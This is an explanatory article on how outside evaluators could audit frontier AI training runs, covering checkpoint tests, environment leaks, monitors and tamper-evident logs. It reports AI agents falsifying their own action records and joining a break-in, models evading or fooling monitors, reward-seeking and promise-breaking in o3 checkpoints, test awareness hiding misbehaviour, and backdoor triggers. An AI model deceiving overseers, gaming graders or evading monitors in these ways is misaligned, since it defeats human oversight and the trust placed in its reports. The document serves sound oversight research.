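Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, opens with a summary that mainly compares the model with earlier ones. In long conversations, for example, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5, but handled requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. Anthropic also found that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious ones least often.

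Such comparisons are useful evidence of what the model can and will do now. But comparing two finished models cannot show when in training a change happened or which reward caused it. If training rewarded helpfulness on security tasks, fewer refusals could be a side effect that the designers expected and accepted, or one that surprised them. The entries on intent and known failures in a Reward Report are meant to distinguish these cases.

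The cards also go out of date quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the first Astra card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful differences between the training summary in Anthropic's new card and those in previous ones. An outsider would need a log to tell whether the training had changed little or the summary was too general to show the changes.

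### Reporting errors in the training environments

Other developers have described the errors they found in their rewards and environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on a system trained with collective rewards. Its developers checked the environments before training and kept checking them during the run by examining rollouts. They made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories.

Some environments leaked the answers. SWE-rebench V2, a coding environment, returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and SWE-Gym left the correct solution in the project's version history, where the agent could look it up. Others had broken tasks. R2E-Gym contained problems with no text, and 982 tasks in TMax-15K needed programs that were missing. All of these environments were openly available, so other developers may have trained on them with the same faults.

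Such fixes change how an evaluator should read a learning curve. Suppose a model can solve 40% of its tasks without help, but one task in ten leaks the answer and the model passes all of those. Its pass rate is 0.9 × 40% + 10%, or 46%. When the developers close the leak, the rate drops to 40%. An evaluator without a dated record of the fix might mistake the drop for a collapse in training, and might also have overestimated the model's skill by six percentage points before it.

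Fixing a leak doesn't necessarily undo what the model learned from it. *Avalon-M1* cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that reward hacks learned in real coding environments led to wider misbehaviour, including sabotage. An evaluator would therefore want to know how many fixes were made and how many training steps came before each one.

A version number makes it easier to tell when an environment was fixed. According to *INTELLECT-3* (2025), many training programs keep their environments in folders inside the main code, which makes versions hard to track. Its developers instead use an open registry called the Environments Hub, where each environment is a separate package with its own version and a fixed list of the software it needs. A report can then name the exact version a model trained on, and an outsider can download that package and look for leaks.

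### Legal duties to document training

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act sets out the technical documentation for high-risk systems. Rubinlake's *Model Cards and Datasheets*, a guide for companies, quotes its requirement to include, where relevant, "datasheets describing the training methodologies and techniques and the training data sets used". On that wording alone, a developer could describe its algorithm and data accurately without explaining what it intended the reward to achieve.

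The transparency chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models includes a Model Documentation Form, as Rubinlake notes. If such a form goes only to a regulator, it can't help an independent evaluator interpret a checkpoint or a learning curve.

Under SB 315 in Illinois, a third-party auditor comes once a year and has to reconstruct what the developer did in the meantime. A log written at the time would be better evidence than staff members' memories of why they changed a reward ten months earlier.

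## Outside access to the training of frontier models

Even a complete log is the developer's own account of its training. To check that account, an outside evaluator needs access to the model or the material behind it.

### What each kind of access reveals

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap by distinguishing between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for evaluation.

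With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability of each possible token or some of the network's activations. White-box access gives a full view of the internals, including gradients, and lets evaluators train the model further.

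Deeper access can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a model cheats on a task 2% of the time at one checkpoint and 4% of the time at a later one, and the first token of its answer determines whether it cheats. An evaluator who can only read answers would need about 1,140 from each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An evaluator who can see token probabilities could get both rates from one query to each checkpoint. White-box access would also let the evaluator test the model's plasticity by briefly training it on a new task.

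However, a finished model shows only the result of its training. To find out how the model got there, an evaluator needs material such as checkpoints, rollouts, environments and logs:

| Kind of access | What an evaluator can do with it | What it can reveal about training |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | Read answers and perhaps reasoning | What the model can do at the end |
| Internals of the finished model | Read probabilities and activations, train it further | What it has stored, and whether it can still learn a chosen task |
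| Intermediate checkpoints | Give each one the same tests | When a tendency appeared, grew or vanished |
| Rollouts, environments and training data | Search for rewarded misbehaviour, test environments for loopholes | What the training encouraged |
| Logs and records of decisions | Match changes in the model to changes in the training | What the developer noticed and how it responded |

Some facts about training would be almost impossible to work out from a model's answers. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe a configuration error that Anthropic reported in its own training. In 8% of training episodes, the reward depended partly on what the model wrote in the scratchpad where it reasons. This could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good whether or not it reflects what the model is doing.

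There is also some experimental evidence that this material helps. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an earlier auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both, the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

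The taxonomy paper combines access to the model and information about it into three levels, and matches each to a standard in the code of practice. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which Charnock and colleagues consider suitable for a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with significantly greater capabilities. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a very large jump in capabilities or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. Even with full access, a short testing period limits what evaluators can do. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

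These levels are for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where the finished model is usually the right thing to test. If a model can explain how to build a weapon, it is dangerous however it learned to do so. A model's training history matters more when evaluators want to know its goals, because a model can behave well in a test for several different reasons.

### Training-run evaluation, step by step

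A training-run evaluation tests checkpoints and rollouts from the course of training. It has four main steps:

1. The evaluator and the developer choose checkpoints from across the run.
2. The evaluator gives every checkpoint the same tests, with the same settings.
3. The evaluator plots how often each checkpoint shows a tendency, such as reasoning about how a grader will score it.
4. Where a tendency jumps between two checkpoints, the evaluator inspects the environments and data that the developer used between them.

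Here are invented results from a run of 10,000 steps, with 300 answers per checkpoint:

| Training step | 0 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that reason about the grader | 2% | 3% | 4% | 15% | 9% | 3% |

The margin of error is about 2 points at 4% and 4 points at 15%, so the jump after step 4,000 is probably not due to chance. Someone who tested only the finished model would have seen 3% and found nothing unusual.

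The evaluator next asks for the checkpoint from step 5,000, which scores 14%. The one from step 4,500 scores 4%, and the one from step 4,750 scores 14%. With these three extra checkpoints, the evaluator can place the jump between steps 4,500 and 4,750. At 8,192 rollouts per step, that leaves about 2 million rollouts to search instead of 82 million for the entire run.

Suppose the developer added a coding environment with a faulty grader at step 4,600. The timing suggests that the environment may have caused the jump but doesn't prove it, because the developer may have changed something else in the same period. For stronger evidence, the developer could return to the checkpoint from step 4,500 and train from it several times with the new environment and several times without it. This would take far less compute than repeating the whole run.

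The method works less well if a tendency rises slowly throughout training, because no interval stands out and the cause may be a small pressure in each of hundreds of environments.

### Apollo Research's proposal

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outside evaluations of training runs become standard for frontier models. Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding intentions or abilities from developers. It plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the proposal.

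The proposal starts with tests on checkpoints, because they require no access to the training data. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them and returns the rollouts. Letting the evaluator query the checkpoints directly is better, because one surprising answer often leads to the next question. In the invented run above, an evaluator with a fixed set of six checkpoints would have found the jump but could not have narrowed it down.

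Data inspections go further, covering the fine-tuning examples, then the environments and reward models, and finally the rollouts. To interpret rollouts, an evaluator also has to know how the learning rule uses them. The group scoring common in language model training compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. If every answer to a prompt cheats successfully, none beats the average, so cheating isn't reinforced. If only one answer cheats and it alone gets the reward, the update makes cheating more likely. An evaluator who only counted cheating answers would wrongly conclude that the first case reinforces cheating more than the second.

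Apollo Research suggests several ways to begin giving outside evaluators access despite developers' worries about trade secrets. The developer could share only the data between two nearby checkpoints that behave differently, or use an old training run. The evaluator could also send instructions for an AI grader and get back only the scores, although it would probably need to see some raw data to improve those instructions.

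The last part of the proposal is a process review, in which the developer records what it noticed during training and how it reacted. If mentions of cheating begin to appear in a model's reasoning, the developer might fix the faulty grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or it might train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Both responses are understandable, but if the developer adds more of these examples whenever it sees something alarming, the effect becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasoning. Apollo Research acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this training is acceptable.

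Developers already examine their own training runs. The argument for involving outsiders is that developers mainly look for faults that hurt the product, and scheming may not hurt the product if it doesn't show in the finished model. The public also has little reason to trust a developer's claim that no checkpoint schemed when the evidence is secret. Apollo Research is optimistic about the burden of outside evaluation, because the work can run alongside training and need not delay a release.

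### Why the finished model may show less

A scheming model can pass a test of its final checkpoint only if it chooses well when to misbehave and evaluators can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other circumstances. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a longer version of the proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, explains how training could produce both conditions.

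One reason is that a model learns during training where bad behavior is penalized. Suppose the cleaning robot loses reward for breaking a vase only if a camera sees it. An early checkpoint might break a vase in 20% of episodes, whether or not the camera can see it. A late one might break none in view of the camera but still break one in 20% of episodes in a blind corner. If cameras cover the evaluator's whole test room, the late checkpoint gets a perfect score, and only the early one reveals the problem. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and a capable language model could learn much finer distinctions.

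The evidence in a model's reasoning may fade too. A model that has just discovered a strategy probably has to spell it out, but it may not need to after more practice, and many developers penalise long answers. Training a model to sound helpful and harmless may also change how it words its reasoning. And a developer that finds alarming reasoning has a motive to clean it up before release.

A possible example comes from the LessWrong version, which reports that GPT-5.6 mentioned less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being evaluated in Apollo Research's tests of covert action. It suggests that GPT-5.6 recognised the tests so easily that it didn't need to write this down. GPT-5.6 may instead have recognised fewer tests, and the lower count alone can't show which explanation is right.

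The author is "very uncertain" about the argument as a whole, but puts the chance that scheming would be detectable during training and much harder to detect afterwards at more than about 50%. Nobody has yet seen a coherent schemer emerge from real training, so this estimate is a judgement. If scheming were invisible throughout training, examining checkpoints wouldn't reveal it. If researchers learned to detect scheming reliably from a network's internals, outsiders would no longer need the training history to detect it.

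A model's training history is useful to outside evaluators when a property is hard to test for in the released model, even if only the released model can harm anyone. The author accepts that if a checkpoint used slurs and the released model doesn't, the checkpoint is irrelevant, because anyone can test the released model for slurs. But suppose a developer has trained a model to insert security flaws into code whenever a secret phrase appears in the prompt. An evaluator would have to guess the phrase to see this behaviour in the finished model, but the phrase would probably appear in the training data.

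### Awareness of being evaluated

The best-known figures on such changes are for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues, citing Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), report that the rate of references to being evaluated in the model's output rose from 2% to over 20% during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning.

This rise could distort other measurements. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of answers when it doesn't notice a test and in none when it does. If the share of answers in which it notices the test rises from 2% to 20%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.8% to 8.0%, even though the model's behaviour outside tests has not improved. An evaluator who compares checkpoints should therefore plot test awareness next to every other tendency.

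The figure counts only what the model wrote. A model could become more aware of being tested without mentioning it, or could mention existing awareness more often. The rise is good evidence that something changed during training, but weaker evidence of how often the model recognised a test.

With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research compared an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 with the released model. When the model was given no particular goal, the released version schemed half as often as the early checkpoint. When the prompt strongly pushed the model towards a goal, the rate did not change significantly. An evaluator who tested only the early checkpoint would therefore have overestimated the released model's tendency to scheme only in the first setting. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo Research also used earlier checkpoints for comparison when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6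 Sol in July 2026.

### Reward-seeking across o3's checkpoints

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports a more elaborate experiment on four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused training, without safety training. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model is normally hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers want, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. To distinguish them, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader, just as an evaluator can move the exit to find out what the cleaning robot is heading for.

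They did this with synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, written by a language model. One copy of a checkpoint trained on about 4,600 documents describing a grader that rewards a certain choice, and about as many describing an authority, such as the model's users, that prefers the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate behavior they had read about.

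The opposing authority is necessary because a model that learns only that the grader likes something may conclude that users like it too. It could then follow the grader's preference to please users.

In the first set of experiments, the choices were harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two versions of each. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over each of the other authorities rose from the earliest to the latest checkpoint. Preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little, though they would be expected to grow too if later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The researchers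 also examined other explanations, such as longer reasoning, and found none that adequately accounted for the rise. On two of the four main tests, however, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

The second set of experiments was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish its coding task. Each percentage below comes from about 300 attempts:

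| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the promise after documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Broke the promise after documents about a grader that rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |
| Ratio of the odds | 2.1 | 68 |

In the last row, 87% means odds of about 6.7 to 1 and 9% means odds of about 0.1 to 1, a ratio of 68. For the coding styles, the researchers used the logarithm of this ratio, because a gap in percentage points can't grow much when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

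The late checkpoint broke promises about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so that figure doesn't show that the documents taught it to break them. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, possibly because they drew attention to honesty in general. The important result is therefore that the gap grew. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

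To check the method, they applied it to models trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

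Searching for talk about graders would have revealed less. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run reasoned about the grader in nearly the same share of transcripts, 30% and 32%. Models may also track their graders without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. An outsider would need access to both the model's internals and its training rollouts to repeat that check.

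The study covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. If the method finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the reason may be that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The study also did not trace the rise to particular environments, which would be the fourth step of a training-run evaluation. OpenAI's staff did most of the training work, so the study shows what a developer and an evaluator can find together, and an outsider could not have done it without that help.

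### METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, did the first one in March 2026. METR says one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents.

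Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluator found three flaws in the monitoring. Changing one setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, which the monitoring did not cover. The monitoring also missed subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. Simple tricks reliably fooled the AI monitors, even when the evaluator had warned them about the attack. METR thought the first flaw would have been very hard to guess without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence for the value of working inside the company.

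The second engagement followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. They had planned to stay two days but stayed six. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI tools to analyse them.

Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators had agreed on seven questions in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and the records they received had gaps.

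At Anthropic, METR tested the safeguards around agents at work. At OpenAI, the investigators examined what agents had done during an internal evaluation. Neither engagement studied a training run. The investigators found that one of the agents' main motivations was a wish to understand how the scorer worked. This resembles the reward-seeking in the o3 run, and Charnock and colleagues take it as a sign that later models still have the tendency. But the investigators could not test when that motivation arose, which would have required earlier checkpoints of the same model.

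An embedded assessment could include a training-run evaluation. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators test intermediate checkpoints, read the developer's own results from during training, and examine a random sample of reinforcement learning environments. If 20 of 1,000 environments have a serious loophole, a random sample of 100 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. This figure holds only if the evaluator draws the sample, since a developer could choose 100 environments it had already repaired.

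Evaluators would also need to design their own tests. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, an experimental reward-seeking model the company had trained, but the same checkpoint was strongly inclined to take part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. If evaluators ran only the developer's standard tests on every checkpoint of a model like this, the results could look reassuring throughout training.

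### The commitments of September 2026

After these two engagements, the heads of both companies promised outside evaluators more access. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, which Charnock and colleagues describe as an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

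The companies had promised these arrangements but not yet put them in place when Charnock and colleagues described them in September. They do not say whether either company promised access to checkpoints, environments or training logs. The term "employee-like" does not settle this, because an employee who handles security incidents may never see a reward function. Charnock and colleagues propose a more precise standard, under which evaluators would have the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. The developer would have to give a reason for refusing a request.

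They also want the assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A team that arrives for three weeks can test saved checkpoints, but it can't get an extra checkpoint from a run that ended months earlier unless the developer kept one. A permanent team could ask for more frequent checkpoints during training as soon as a tendency began to rise.

On 1 October, Apollo Research published its own proposal for embedded evaluations of scheming. It sets out four claims a developer's safety case should make and argues that evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify them. Like the September paper, it describes what evaluators should get. To judge what either company has delivered, a reader would need to know which training materials its evaluators can open, whether they can choose the checkpoints, and whether they can publish an unfavourable result.

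### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues tested whether deeper access always helps, and whether an auditor can make up for less of it with more data or computing power. They simulated audits by training small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how many layers of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large the probe was. Then they compared the results on three tasks:

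| Task | Models audited | Queries | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Detect whether the developer passed off the answer to another input as the real one | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access, above all to early hidden layers |
| Detect lies in a language model's answers | 4 models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | The first hidden layer the auditor could see |

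It makes sense that data matters most in the first task, because the auditor has to estimate an average. Suppose a model's average scores for two groups differ by 0.15, and individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3. With two queries per group, the standard error of the measured difference is 0.30, which is too large for the result to be useful. With 50 per group, it is 0.06, and the difference is fairly clear.

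For lie detection, more data and a larger probe helped modestly. When the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, larger probes still helped, but deeper access did not always improve the results. A probe with access to more of the network may learn details specific to the lies in its training data.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that one resource can sometimes replace another. If a developer refuses to show a model's hidden layers, an auditor might negotiate for more queries instead. Such substitutions don't work for every task, and they recommend basing an auditor's resources on the purpose of the audit. Their results are a lower bound, since a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. They measure computing power by the size of the probe, which has at most 200,000 parameters, so their experiments are of little use for estimating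 costs like that of analysing the OpenAI transcripts.

All three tasks concerned finished models. The study did not vary access to checkpoints, environments or training logs, so it can't show how many extra queries such access is worth. In the invented run that peaked at 15% at step 6,000, another 10,000 queries to the final model would have measured its 3% more precisely but would not have revealed the earlier peak. Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to documentation and logs. To adapt it to training runs, researchers could hide a known fault at a known step, then measure how many checkpoints an auditor needs to find it.

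## Whether a report on learning can be trusted

An evaluator with full access to a developer's logs can still reach a wrong conclusion, because the logs may be wrong. Suppose the cleaning robot broke a vase in 50 of its last 1,000 episodes, but its report gives the number as 20. This could happen in four ways:

- The record is incomplete. The logging program crashed during 100 episodes, including 30 in which the robot broke a vase.
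- The record is false. For 30 of the breakages, the log contains an entry stating that no vase broke.
- The measure does not track what it is supposed to track. The log counts crashes picked up by a microphone, and 30 of the vases fell silently onto a carpet.
- Training spoiled the measure. The microphone used to pick up 45 of every 50 breakages. The designers then added a penalty for each crash it picked up, and the robot learned to knock vases onto the carpet.

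Each problem needs its own check. A second copy of the log might recover the lost episodes, for example, but it would contain the same false entries and leave out the same vases.

### Missing and false entries in the OpenAI investigation

When METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they had two records of the same events, the message board and the transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, checked one against the other. They had AI tools search the transcripts for the action that posted each of 100 random messages. The tools found the action for 93 messages. For six more, they found the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript had stopped too early or was missing a stretch of activity.

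The investigators concluded that their transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Their estimate of 93% came from a sample of 100, so the margin of error runs from about 86% to 97%. The estimate covers only activity that left a message on the board.

OpenAI had selected an earlier set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Tracing messages showed that this set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Without the tracing, the investigators might have thought the earlier set was complete.

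They also found that in over 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. All the cases were small tests and easy to spot, but an earlier search for deception had missed them. Wijk and colleagues found no larger or subtler falsification, though they acknowledge that a good enough one might leave no trace in a transcript. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. Because the false entries came from the agents under investigation, an evaluator has to ask what could write to a log as well as whether the developer is honest.

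A complete and accurate record can still lead to a false report if it is summarised badly. The investigators relied on AI agents for most of the analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

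### What a 90% detection rate covers

Developers also use AI monitors to look for reward hacking during training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that its monitoring detected about 90% of the different reward hacks in a test. A hack counted as detected if the monitor flagged it often enough to rate it as a severe issue, so the figure is not the share of all cheating episodes that the monitor caught.

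The difference can be large. Suppose a test covers 20 hacks and the monitor detects 18, or 90%. In the training run, each of those 18 occurs in 100 episodes and each of the other two in 5,000. If the monitor flags every episode with one of the 18 hacks and none of the rest, it catches 1,800 of 11,800 hacking episodes, or about 15%.

Three days after publishing the document, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that the test covered one key component of the monitoring and not the full system, which may do better. METR's *MALT* (2025) reports a similar-looking figure: the best monitors caught around 80% to 90% of the runs with the target behaviour, while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. That is a share of runs, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

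Both tests used known examples, so they provide little evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. This limitation has already affected Anthropic, which acknowledges in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests that directly target the behaviour.

### An error that exposed reasoning to the reward

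Anthropic tries to keep a model's written reasoning away from the code that calculates rewards. The error mentioned earlier, which affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, gave that code access to the reasoning. According to Anthropic, the affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic accepts that the error would have put some training pressure on the reasoning, but does not know whether it significantly changed how the final model reasons.

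Code that has access to a model's reasoning does not necessarily score it. In the comments on the Alignment Forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one reader argued that exposing the reasoning probably had no effect, because the reward in the affected areas depends only on whether the model completed the task. A reply pointed out that an AI grader may also have instructions about good conduct, and would then mark down a model that wrote about its plan to cheat. The post describes a test that could settle this, which is to change only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and check whether the reward changes.

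The post also argues that somebody could have found the error with little effort by reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received. The error affected 8% of episodes, so 100 random examples would almost certainly include at least one affected episode. But an earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, and 100 random examples would have at most about a 1% chance of including one of those.

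### Why training on a signal can spoil it

If a developer adds a monitor's verdict to the reward, the learning rule reinforces both better behavior and misbehavior that the monitor misses, because either can increase the model's reward.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 3 if its code passes the tests and 0 otherwise. It can solve 35% of the problems honestly, for an average reward of 1.05, or it can cheat and always pass. A monitor catches 90% of the cheating and cancels the reward, so cheating earns 0.3 on average. But suppose the monitor catches all cheating in the usual style of answer, which accounts for 80% of cases, and only half of the cheating in a second style. A model that cheats only in the second style earns 1.5 on average, more than it would by working honestly. As the model shifts to that style, the monitor's detection rate falls from 90% to 50%. If the monitor's mistakes were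 random instead, changing style would not increase the model's average reward.

Wong and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with a small language model. When they simply penalised answers that a monitor flagged, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work during training. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes did as well or better, even at 70% accuracy.

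Some of the monitors were probes that read the model's internal activity. Wong and colleagues trained one on examples from three runs with reward hacking, and it prevented the hacking when they repeated those runs. It also suppressed hacking in runs with new seeds, but there the model's internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. An evaluator could see little reward hacking and not realise that the probe had become less reliable.

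Training on a monitor can also help. Wong and colleagues used their findings to design better interventions for their medical chat and biography environments, and some of these reduced reward hacking to its level before training. They also found that monitors with more influence on the reward suppressed more hacking but taught the model to evade them more often. The model had about 4 billion parameters and wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the same designs may not work on a frontier model.

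A developer can also use a signal without putting it in the reward. Baker and colleagues monitored a model's reasoning and found faults in the environments early enough for developers to fix them during training. Fixing a faulty grader removes the reason to cheat and leaves the monitor as informative as before. Baker and colleagues also found that penalising the model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

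Anthropic likewise says that it doesn't train directly against its monitors or alignment audits. If one of them reveals a problem, staff build a separate test that recreates it, try fixes on that test, and take the training data for the fix from a third source. For the robot, this would mean using the microphone only to discover the breakages, measuring them in a special test room, and training in other rooms. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors still influence training indirectly, because staff act on what they find.

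In another test, which suggests why the separation matters, Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite records of reward hacks to make them harder to detect. With one attempt, the model never got a hack below the threshold for a severe issue, but with many attempts and feedback from the monitor, it did so for about 40% of them. Anthropic considers the version with feedback unrealistically harsh because its models do not get such feedback in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a new classifier for high-risk training environments that the company modified to avoid giving models a reason to evade it.

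### Repeating part of a run

One way to check for false records is to repeat some of the training. An evaluator can do this by hand for the cleaning robot. In its log, the value one move from the exit is 0.19 after the second episode. With a step size of 0.1, the next value should be 0.19 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.19), or about 0.27. If the log has 0.40 instead, either the entry or the stated step size is wrong.

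For a neural network, the evaluator loads a stored checkpoint, trains it with the recorded data and settings, and compares the result with the next stored checkpoint. The command that repeats a CleanRL run makes this fairly easy for small agents. Small differences between processors can make two full runs diverge, but they have less time to build up over a short stretch of training.

Checking a few stretches may miss a forgery. Suppose a developer divides a run into 100 stretches and falsifies ten. An evaluator who repeats five at random has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the false ones, and would need to repeat 25 for a 95% chance. The developer must not know in advance which stretches the evaluator will pick.

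Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the model produces its own training data. Successfully repeating the training shows that the recorded rollouts and rewards would lead to the next checkpoint, but not that the model generated those rollouts. The evaluator can partly test this by calculating how likely the stored checkpoint was to generate each rollout, and can check the rewards by running the grader again.

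### Committing to logs with a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. A developer can send an evaluator the hash of each day's log without revealing the log. If the evaluator later sees the log, they can recalculate the hash to check whether anyone has changed the log since.

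If an entry is easy to guess, such as a vase penalty of 0.2, an outsider could hash every plausible value and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a secret random number to the entry before hashing it. The developer can also combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer reveal one rollout from the 8.2 million in the earlier example and use just 23 other hashes to prove that it belongs to the original set.

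Hashes would have helped with one doubt in the OpenAI investigation. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. Daily hashes kept elsewhere would have revealed changes to older messages. They would not have exposed the false entries in the transcripts, because those entries were false from the start and a hash only reveals later changes.

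### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a formal test that repeats part of a training run, so that developers could show they had trained a model themselves and not stolen it. The developer stores checkpoints, settings and the order of the training data. A verifier repeats selected stretches of the training and accepts the proof if each result is close enough to the next stored checkpoint. The researchers argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training the model.

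Zhang, Liu and colleagues soon showed how to forge a proof of learning with less computation, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022). Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included some of the test's inventors, then showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that this attack worked only against weaker versions of the test, but that other attacks took less computation and worked more widely. They concluded that nobody could prove such a test secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

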